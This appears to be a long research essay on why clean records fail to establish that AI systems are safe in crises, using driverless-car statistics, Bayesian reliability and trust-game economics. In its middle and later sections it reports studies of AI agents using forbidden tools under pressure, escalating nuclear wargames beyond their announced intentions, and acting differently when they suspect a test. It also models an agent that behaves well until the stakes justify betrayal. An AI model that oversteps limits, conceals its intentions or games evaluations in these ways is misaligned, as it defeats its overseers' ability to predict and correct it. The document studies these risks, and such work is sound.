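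Knowing how a system is built doesn't remove the need for very long tests. Suppose a company builds two programs to do the same job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail together only once in ten billion hours, and testing each one separately takes a manageable 300,000 hours. But the failures may not be independent, because two teams of programmers may well make the same mistake on the same difficult case. To find out how often the programs fail together, testers would have to wait for joint failures, which are too rare to observe. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about safety monitors in self-driving cars. A monitor may well make a car safer, but testers can't measure its effectiveness separately from the car it monitors, so adding one doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate safety.

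### The mileage of driverless cars

The best-known test of this argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers have roughly 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure that again follows from the rule of three. Strigini (2021) puts this at 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 vehicles at 25 miles per hour. Other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them. When the study came out, Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not support statistical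 conclusions about safety.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has gone far beyond that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the estimated reduction was 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

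Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the federal government. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The institute estimated that the injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower than the human rate, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. The overall advantage varied between cities. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) gives 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate than human drivers in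 Austin, where the sample was small.

So a long record can settle a question about common events. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and after hundreds of millions of miles a fivefold difference is unlikely to be luck. But Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding about fatal crashes, even though its total is almost exactly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That calculation required no deaths, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a Tucson news report, describes one in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. A single fatal crash, regardless of fault, raises the distance required from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

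Waymo's record also has the same weaknesses as the grid adviser's. It combines miles from many software releases, because dividing them by release would leave too few miles for each one. The comparison covers only surface streets, and none of the cities has much snow. Despite hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

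One company's record does not transfer to another either. In July 2026, Electrek put Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles. Even if Tesla had had no crashes in those miles, by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as almost eight crashes per million miles, about twice the injury-crash rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities.

Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that proof of safety would come after deployment. There is now strong evidence that driverless taxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but it came from carrying passengers on public roads. Someone had to allow that before the proof existed, on grounds other than the record.

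### Adding evidence from before the record began

The rule of three assumes no prior knowledge of a system, but engineers have usually tested the system in simulations, reviewed its design and seen how similar systems behaved. Some regulators already rely heavily on such evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation regulators don't ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults, only for a demonstration that its makers followed good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks, including statistical testing.

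Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. An assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for how reliable the system might be, and updates it as results come in. Bishop and colleagues report that if assessors begin with 90 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than the target for fatalities, they need 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 95 per cent confidence that it meets the target, a quarter of the original 275 million. They need fewer miles because the driving only has to raise the odds that the car is safe from 9:1 to 19:1.

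A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those probabilities. Assessors tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve, which can determine the answer even though nobody has a reason to believe the curve is right. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement the assessor can defend, such as "I am 50 per cent confident that this system has no dangerous fault". It then searches every prior consistent with that statement and reports the most pessimistic result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version that starts from an expert's uncertain belief in a single claim.

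The grid adviser's five emergencies are few enough to show how this works. Suppose that before any of them its engineers had 50 per cent confidence that it had no design fault that could cause harm in an emergency. If it does have one, let q be the chance that the fault causes harm in any given emergency. After five clean emergencies, the chance of harm in the sixth is

0.5 × (1 − q)^5 × q ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)^5].

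The engineers don't know q, so they look for the value that gives the highest chance of harm in the sixth emergency. If q is 50 per cent, the fault would almost certainly have shown up already, and the chance of harm is only 1.5 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the fault could easily have stayed hidden so far, but it would probably stay hidden in the sixth emergency too, and the chance of harm is 3.7 per cent. The chance is highest, at about 5 per cent, when q is about 21 per cent. So whatever q is, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the sixth emergency will pass without harm.

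Bishop and colleagues provide a table of such results for any length of record. The table below applies their figures to a record of five clean emergencies. Each entry shows how confident an assessor must have been, before the record began, that the system was fault-free.

| Emergencies still to come | For 90% confidence of no harm | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
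| 25 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 500 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record turns a moderate belief into a fairly strong one if only one emergency lies ahead, but adds almost nothing if there are 500. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about testing, arguing that confidence about a period much longer than the test has to come mostly from evidence other than testing. Bishop and colleagues therefore propose allowing a limited amount of operation, then using the results to justify more. In their main example, the assessor starts with about 90 per cent confidence that a vehicle has no dangerous fault. Clean operation then supports roughly 94 per cent confidence that five times as much further operation will be safe. A fixed fleet that ran for two months without a mishap could thus run for another ten months.

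The 5 per cent is much lower than the earlier bound of 45 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the record, while the 5 per cent is the chance that the adviser fails next time, allowing for the possibility that it has no faults. All of the improvement comes from the engineers' initial 50 per cent confidence that it has none, which is a lot of confidence to have in a machine-learning system. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a self-driving car meant for ordinary public roads is free of faults. For such cars they use a weaker claim, that accidents are very rare, and they accept it only for a short initial period with a few test vehicles.

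Initial confidence can also be badly wrong, even after expensive checks. Bishop and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 rocket carried a control system that was certain to destroy it. Their 2024 paper *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of failed safety assessments.

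The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as does the paper's preprint, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). Monthly retraining breaks that assumption, so the engineers would have to repeat their tests and reviews on the new version before claiming 50 per cent confidence again. If they traced a single harmful recommendation to the adviser's design, they would know the system was not fault-free. Their confidence would drop to zero, and they would need a different argument.

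Some safety specialists reject the approach for public roads. A talk described on the blog Safe Autonomy argues that relying on mishap-free testing, even with a claim that the system is "probably perfect", exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased updates do too. It recommends expanding operation only as the wider safety case (the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough) improves. The objection is strongest when the initial confidence is little more than hope. When that confidence is based on design reviews and tests, the two positions are closer, since both make operation depend on evidence gathered in advance. We still can't determine mathematically whether a 5 per cent chance of harm is acceptable. On the invented grid, residents of the district that the adviser wants to cut off bear that risk, and nobody has asked whether they accept it.

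## How AI systems behave when conditions become a crisis

An AI system with a long, clean record can still fail in its first serious emergency, commonly in one of four ways. The system may receive inputs unlike those it learned from. A deadline or other pressure may change what it chooses. Many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. Too many copies may ask for help at once for the people supervising them to keep up. Routine use provides little evidence about any of these failures, because the inputs are usually familiar, little is urgent, and copies run into trouble at different times.

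### Unfamiliar inputs

A machine-learning system learns a rule that fits its training examples but may be badly wrong outside them. For example, the heat that a current produces in a power line grows with the square of the current. Suppose the invented grid adviser has only ever seen lines carrying between 80 and 100 per cent of their normal maximum, and has learned a straight-line rule instead:

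heat = 1.8 × current − 0.8,

where 1 stands for the normal maximum of each quantity.

| Current | True heat | Heat according to the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 2.80 |

The rule is never off by more than 0.01 within the range it learned from, so thousands of routine recommendations would reveal nothing wrong. If other lines fail and this one has to carry double its normal maximum, the rule underestimates the heat by 30 per cent, and the adviser might keep a line in service that is about to fail. Engineers could easily prevent this particular error by building in the physics. But a large model contains many learned rules that nobody has written down, and its errors can look just like correct answers.

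Emergencies also tend to make information worse, as sensors fail and messages arrive late or incomplete. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested similar conditions on AI agents that plan trips. One version stretched the task beyond fifty steps and gave the agents no feedback. In another, the agents' tools sometimes returned temporary errors, partial results or small formatting faults. The agents broke more rules in both versions, although the rules were the same. They neglected the user's explicit requirements, such as the budget, more than common-sense ones, so a plan could look sensible and still ignore what the user had asked for. Trip planning is very different from running a grid, but an operator with four minutes would find it hard to catch that kind of error.

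### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, the power failed in nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage darkened traffic lights at major intersections and stopped many of Waymo's driverless taxis. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Mijares Torres, Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers were affected and describes videos of the taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

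The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But sometimes a car requests confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

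Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the delays, but a hypothetical fleet shows how suddenly a backlog can appear. Suppose there are 1,000 cars, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of asking for help in any given minute, and enough staff to answer 20 requests a minute. On average, five cars ask each minute. If they ask independently, the chance of more than 20 asking in the same minute is less than one in a million, so the company seems to have plenty of staff. Then a power cut raises each car's chance to 4 per cent. About 40 cars ask in the first minute, and the queue grows by about 20. After five minutes, about 90 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes. A smaller outage that tripled the usual number of requests would have caused no lasting backlog, so the company would have had no warning.

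The robotaxis all needed help at once because they ran the same software and met the same problem. A record that counts crossings one at a time can't show this, just as separate tests of two programs can't show how often both will fail together. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first to clear a street. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

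Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

Fewer requests for confirmation should mean shorter queues, but each request also gave staff a chance to catch a mistake. If the new software contains an error about dark intersections, every car will have it, and fewer cars will request a check. The 7,000 crossings are reasonable evidence that the cars make good decisions without help, although staff had presumably confirmed some of those decisions. The earlier arrangement wasn't obviously safer, because a slow check can leave a car blocking a fire engine.

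If neighbouring power companies used the same AI adviser, each copy might recommend importing power from the others at the same moment. If the operators then all called the manufacturer to ask whether the advice was sound, some would have to wait for its engineers to answer.

### Agents under pressure

The Waymo fleet had problems even though every car followed its usual rules. Experiments with language models suggest that pressure can also lead a system to break rules it normally follows.

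*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents in simulated workplaces. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which was supposed to complete the task. The researchers told the agent not to use the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. They made the safe tool always return an error, so an agent could pass only by leaving the task unfinished. After telling the agent that the error was not its fault, they sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with warnings such as a deadline, lost revenue, scarce computing resources or plans to replace the agent.

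Without pressure messages, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios on average. By the end of the full sequence of messages, the average was 46.9 per cent. Rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet when asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models correctly answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. This is worrying for control rooms, where a dangerous action may well have a bland technical name.

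The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent probably overstates the effect of pressure. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first pressure message but up to 156 in the full test, and a single use of the forbidden tool counted as failure. A constant 3.5 per cent chance of failure in each of the 12 extra rounds would produce the same rise even if the messages had no effect. Some evidence suggests that the messages did have an effect. For example, more than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after one. The distinction between pressure and extra turns may matter less in a real emergency, because the usual remedy may keep failing while the demands grow.

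More recent experiments also find large differences between models. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes agents that made economic decisions over 30 periods while researchers raised the agents' performance targets in steps. Some agents began to break rules they had previously followed, but others complied throughout. Jiang and Tang set tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as reaching a distant place by a deadline when the rules forbade flying. They report that stronger reasoning made matters worse, because models used it to justify the violation. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its use of forbidden tools, and o3, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate. So a power company can't assume that a more capable adviser will be either more or less likely to keep to its safety limits.

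### Simulated nuclear crises

In wargames, models face an opponent as well as pressure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Rivera and colleagues (2024) that most language models escalated conflicts in games between invented nations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play long games against each other.

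GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each had a hidden aggression score, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

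In 95 per cent of the games at least one side passed the threshold that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76 per cent at least one reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The 95 per cent may overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because it counts every action that scored at least as high as a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are only threats. The models differed considerably:

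| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tactical threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when losing.

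Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its median peak score rose from 175 to 900 under a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 with or without one. After GPT-5.2 had held back, opponents sometimes predicted that it would continue to do so, and lost. In one game, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

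Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios. The games with deadlines included one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government, and another whose instructions included the statement "success requires decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these details as much as to the shortage of time. Real emergencies also usually combine high stakes with little time, so the result is still a reason to test a system under both.

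The gap between announced intentions and actions also widened as the conflict escalated, most clearly for Claude. Its actions at the lower end of the scale matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than announced, and at the top 60 per cent were. Part of this pattern arises because Payne counts an action as matching if its score is within 50 points of the announced one. Most of the lower actions are about 10 points apart, but the higher ones are usually 100 or more apart, so a one-step difference counts as a match at the bottom of the scale and a mismatch at the top. Sorting by the action taken also makes high actions more likely to exceed their announcements. Even so, Claude never did less than it had announced at the top of the scale, so its announcements there did not reliably indicate how far it would go.

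### How far the simulations carry over

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Payne also warned the models in the instructions that backing down would look weak and encourage other rivals. A model that escalated may have just been playing the game well. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, so the setting can't have dictated their choices. This is a fair point about their differences, but it doesn't explain what they had in common, including that none of them ever made a concession.

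Jensen and colleagues removed the scoring. They asked eight models to choose one of five responses to each of 76 crises, with different countries in the leading role. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. These figures count single answers, whereas Payne's 95 per cent counts whole games, so the two can't be compared directly. In Payne's average game, the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing the tactical threshold, 96 per cent of games would pass it.

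Small changes to the question also affected the answers. Three of the eight models gave more nuclear answers when the question included sentences stressing the threat to the country's survival and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times on just 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An operator who acts on an adviser's first answer may therefore want to know whether the adviser would give the same answer again.

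Models may also treat a simulation as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of the nine models tested refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Their choices in the game don't show what they would recommend to someone facing a real decision.

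*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains that results can mislead in either direction when a model suspects a test. The model may behave worse than it would in reality because it thinks the surroundings are fake and nothing seems to be at stake, or better because it thinks someone is examining its conduct. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, gives an example of the second pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent when it didn't. However, the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and in at least one case the model noted that refusing might be the correct answer to the test but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

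Better simulations can reduce this problem for ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in simulations of that use and in traditional handmade tests. The model showed signs of suspecting a test far more often in the handmade tests, while the rate in simulations was much closer to that in real use. But developers can simulate ordinary use because they have so much of it to copy. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever a task has high stakes, because companies probably don't yet use models for such tasks. The grid adviser already has a high-stakes job, so a simulated blackout might seem realistic to it, but its engineers would still have to invent the details of an emergency that has never happened.

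The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how often a system would fail in a real crisis. They are better evidence that a model's behaviour in calm conditions may not predict its behaviour under pressure, since researchers found large changes across different tasks, models and kinds of pressure. The experiments don't show that every model changes.

### Machines that do not panic or tire

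People also make mistakes in emergencies, some of them because they are frightened or exhausted. Machines don't have this problem, and the US Air Force has made use of that since 2014 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, sharp manoeuvres can make a pilot pass out or lose all sense of direction, and combat can demand more attention than a pilot can give. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

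The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save that came a split second before impact, as the pilot was diving steeply to fire at a target. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who had lost consciousness and could not have responded to any warning.

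A dozen saves do not establish a success rate, because the count leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even if the system had worked every time, 12 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. A system that failed one time in five would still be well worth having, because an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground will almost certainly die without help. The failure rate matters more for the grid operator, who might do better to reject the adviser's plan.

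Auto GCAS could also do harm by pulling up when it shouldn't, perhaps in the middle of a fight. The Air Force therefore requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, according to Air Combat Command. By that point, a pilot who was able to pull up would normally have done so. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

Auto GCAS is also easier to test than the adviser. Its engineers know in advance which emergency it has to handle and what counts as success, so they can test that emergency repeatedly without waiting years for one to occur. The system does not learn from its flights, so test results remain valid until someone changes the software or the aircraft, and engineers can then rerun the tests. Auto GCAS acts without asking for confirmation, so it can't overwhelm its supervisors with a surge of requests. All copies could share a fault, but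 one aircraft's failure would not normally endanger another, whereas one stalled taxi can block the next.

The agents that used forbidden tools did so without fear or fatigue, so the invented adviser's lack of both doesn't rule out similar behavior. Jiang and Tang stress that the pressure they describe comes from having fewer safe options as the consequences of failure get worse, not from a psychological state. A grid emergency can create the same pressure. The adviser must also choose between plans that harm different people, and it changes every month.

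A narrow system does nothing outside its task. Auto GCAS does not prevent aircraft from hitting each other, so the Air Force had to develop a separate system for that. The power company could likewise install a fixed device that cuts off one district when a particular line overloads, and test it thoroughly. But in the sixth emergency, that device would help only if its designers had foreseen the problem, and the company bought the adviser partly to handle problems nobody had foreseen.

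## Why good behaviour at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes

Economists who study trust use "agent" to mean any person or machine that acts on someone else's behalf, and they have long worried about agents that wait until the stakes are high to misbehave. None of the failures described so far required this kind of waiting. If an untrustworthy agent gains more by waiting, it will behave well until the stakes are high, and its record up to then will look exactly like a trustworthy agent's.

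Suppose a power company could choose among 100 AI advisers for its grid. Ninety are trustworthy, five would do harm at the first opportunity, and five would do harm only in a serious emergency. After a long run of routine work, the five that would do harm at the first opportunity have done so, which leaves 95 with clean records. Five of those would still do harm in an emergency. The routine work has usefully cut the share of untrustworthy advisers from 10 to 5.3 per cent, but another 10,000 routine recommendations won't cut it further, because the remaining untrustworthy advisers behave just like the trustworthy ones in routine work.

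Routine operation does not reveal an ordinary fault that appears only in emergencies. But engineers can look for such a fault by simulating emergencies, and it will not try to evade detection. An AI adviser that is waiting for a real crisis before it misbehaves might behave well in a simulation if it could tell that nothing real was at stake.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed the position of someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or by doing useful services. That person therefore benefits from building a reputation and, in some situations, from exploiting the trust it has earned. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the idea to politics, with spies among their examples.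 An enemy has a reason to behave like a friend, because doing so brings more opportunities later, and partnerships last until someone exploits the other's trust.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes two models by Sobel. In one, a sender gives information to a receiver, and chance determines how much is at stake each time. In the other, a lender chooses the size of each loan, and the loans grow gradually. The borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The operator in the invented control room is like the receiver, because she doesn't choose when an emergency happens or how bad it is. Her employer is more like the lender, because it decides how much authority to give the adviser on ordinary days.

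An agent with no scruples compares what it would gain by betraying now with what it could still gain from its good reputation. Betrayal becomes attractive when the immediate gain is unusually large or when little time remains to benefit from that reputation, and an emergency can create both conditions at once.

### The trust game

Hua and Watson formalise this comparison as a game. In each period, the principal, who relies on the agent, sets a trust level α between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both earn α and the game continues. If the agent betrays, it gains αx, the principal loses an amount also proportional to α, and the game ends. Only the agent knows x, which measures how tempting betrayal is. "Betrayal" is just the name of a move, so the game does not require the agent to have the motives that Ryan thinks a machine lacks.

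The numbers below are illustrative and are not Hua and Watson's own. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Cooperating for ever at full trust is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An agent whose x is 10 or less can be a lasting partner, and Hua and Watson call it a good type. An agent with a higher x is a bad type and must eventually betray.

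If α stays at 0.1, a bad type with x = 12 gains 1.2 by betraying now, while cooperating for ever is worth 1.0. Cooperating once and then betraying is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.18, so it does best to betray immediately, which reveals its type while it can do little damage. If it knows that α will be 1 in the next period, cooperating now and betraying then is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.9, so it waits.

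A crisis is less predictable than that. Suppose α is 0.1 on ordinary days, but in each future period there is a chance q that a crisis forces it to 1. Let W be the value of cooperating until the crisis comes and then betraying. Then

W = 0.1 + 0.9 × [12q + (1 − q)W],

which gives W = (0.1 + 10.8q) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q). This exceeds 1.2 once q is greater than about 0.2 per cent.

| Chance of a crisis each period | Value of waiting for it | Value of betraying now |
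|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.206% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 1.2 |

The invented grid has had five emergencies in 25 months, which gives a 20 per cent chance of one each month. Even if only one in four were a full-scale crisis, the monthly chance of one would be 5 per cent, about 24 times the level at which waiting becomes worthwhile.

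The 0.2 per cent threshold depends on α, the routine trust level. If α were 0.5, waiting would be worthwhile only if q exceeded about 1.9 per cent; if α were 0.01, 0.02 per cent would be enough. So when a company gives an adviser very little routine authority, it limits the damage on ordinary days but also learns less from them, because a bad type has little reason to misbehave then.

### Raising the stakes slowly

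The usual advice is to start small and give an agent more responsibility as it proves itself. Hua and Watson give the example of a manager with a new employee who may shirk. If she increases his responsibilities too quickly, a bad employee will work hard until he has an important project, then shirk. She has to raise the stakes slowly enough that he would rather shirk early than wait.

An agent with temptation x is indifferent between betraying now, at stakes α, and betraying in the next period if αx = α + 0.9 × (next α) × x. For x = 12, this means the stakes rise by 1.85 per cent per period. If they rise more slowly, the agent does better to betray at once. Going from 0.1 to 1 at this rate takes 126 periods, or more than ten years if each period is a month. An agent with a stronger temptation is easier to expose. With x = 30, the stakes can rise by 7.4 per cent per period, and the climb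 takes 33 periods. In Hua and Watson's solution, trust therefore grows fastest in percentage terms at the beginning, then slows as the greediest types drop out and only those close to the borderline remain.

The starting level of trust depends on how many agents the principal believes are good. In the case solved exactly, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, trust starts at about 0.30 of the maximum if the principal believes a third of agents are good, and at about 0.17 if the principal believes a fifth are. However pessimistic the principal is, some starting level allows lasting cooperation with good agents.

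The principal may also be tempted to abandon her own plan. Suppose she plans to increase trust slowly, in a way that gives every bad type a reason to betray in the first period. If the agent cooperates in that period, she concludes that it must be good and wants to trust it fully at once. But a bad type that foresees this will cooperate in the first period too, so the plan works only if she keeps to the slow schedule even after the record starts to look convincing. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that she would never want to change partway through, and find that under these the bad types betray and leave gradually.

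Experiments with people support starting with low stakes. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. They theorise that cooperation improves when the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger". Hua and Watson cite a laboratory study by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) in which people who knew little about each other built trust when they could begin with low stakes and raise them. They also note that investors in new companies commonly provide money in stages. *Starting Small and Commitment* extends the theory to partnerships in which neither side knows the other's motives, and finds that partners with good motives can still cooperate, however pessimistic they are at first.

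### How a crisis defeats the method

All of this depends on the principal choosing the stakes. A bad type with x = 12 would stay hidden if the stakes were going to rise by much more than 2 per cent, and a grid emergency multiplies them by ten in an evening. Even the possibility of such an emergency is enough to keep a bad type hidden. A 0.2 per cent chance of a tenfold jump raises the expected stakes by 1.85 per cent, the full rise that the slow schedule allowed. If the chance of a crisis is above about 1.2 per cent per period, no bad type will reveal itself at a routine level of 0.1, however large its x.

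Hua and Watson's principal can also set trust (α) to zero and lose nothing, whereas the operator may let the failure spread if she refuses the plan. She also can't choose a small amount of trust, since her screen only lets her accept or reject the plan. Hua and Watson point out that if a principal could choose only between no trust and full trust, and good types were rare enough, she would never trust the agent.

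A crisis can tempt even an agent that would be a good type at steady stakes. Suppose x is 8 and there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis each month. In an ordinary month the agent cooperates, because betrayal gains 0.8 and cooperating for ever is worth 1.4. In a crisis betrayal gains 8, while cooperating gains 1 now and only about 1.3 in future, because the stakes will probably fall back to 0.1 the next month. With these numbers, any agent with x above 2.3 would betray in a crisis, whereas at steady stakes only those with x above 10 would.

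Handling smaller emergencies well doesn't show that an adviser can be trusted either. Suppose the hypothetical adviser has x = 12 and the five emergencies in its record were each 30 per cent as serious as a full-scale crisis. With a 5 per cent monthly chance of a full-scale crisis, betraying in one of them would have gained 3.6, while holding off was worth about 4.6. A bad type would have handled all five correctly, because it would betray only when the stakes passed roughly 40 per cent of the maximum.

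This suggests judging a record by the hardest situation in it. *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) reaches the same result in a related model. In one example, oil companies spend money on green projects to show their commitment to the environment. While business is good, even a company that cares only about its image keeps spending, so people learn nothing about a company's sincerity from its spending. When the return from continuing falls to a new low, an insincere company may quit, so one that continues improves its reputation. The paper uses "stakes" to mean this return, so in its model low stakes are the harder test. If people start with a 50 per cent belief that a company is sincere, and an insincere one would certainly continue, seeing it continue leaves the belief at 50 per cent. If an insincere company would quit half the time, the belief rises to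 67 per cent. After a company has continued through a bad year, easier years do not improve its reputation further, however many there are.

In their model, everyone can see how tempting each period was. But nobody knows what would tempt an AI adviser, so engineers can't confidently rank its 10,000 cases by how tempting they were. They can at least stop treating the number of cases as a measure of how much temptation the adviser has resisted.

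### When the agent reports its own confidence

The agent in the trust game never says anything, but the invented adviser could attach a confidence level to its plan, and an operator with four minutes to decide might give that number a lot of weight. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines when to believe such a number.

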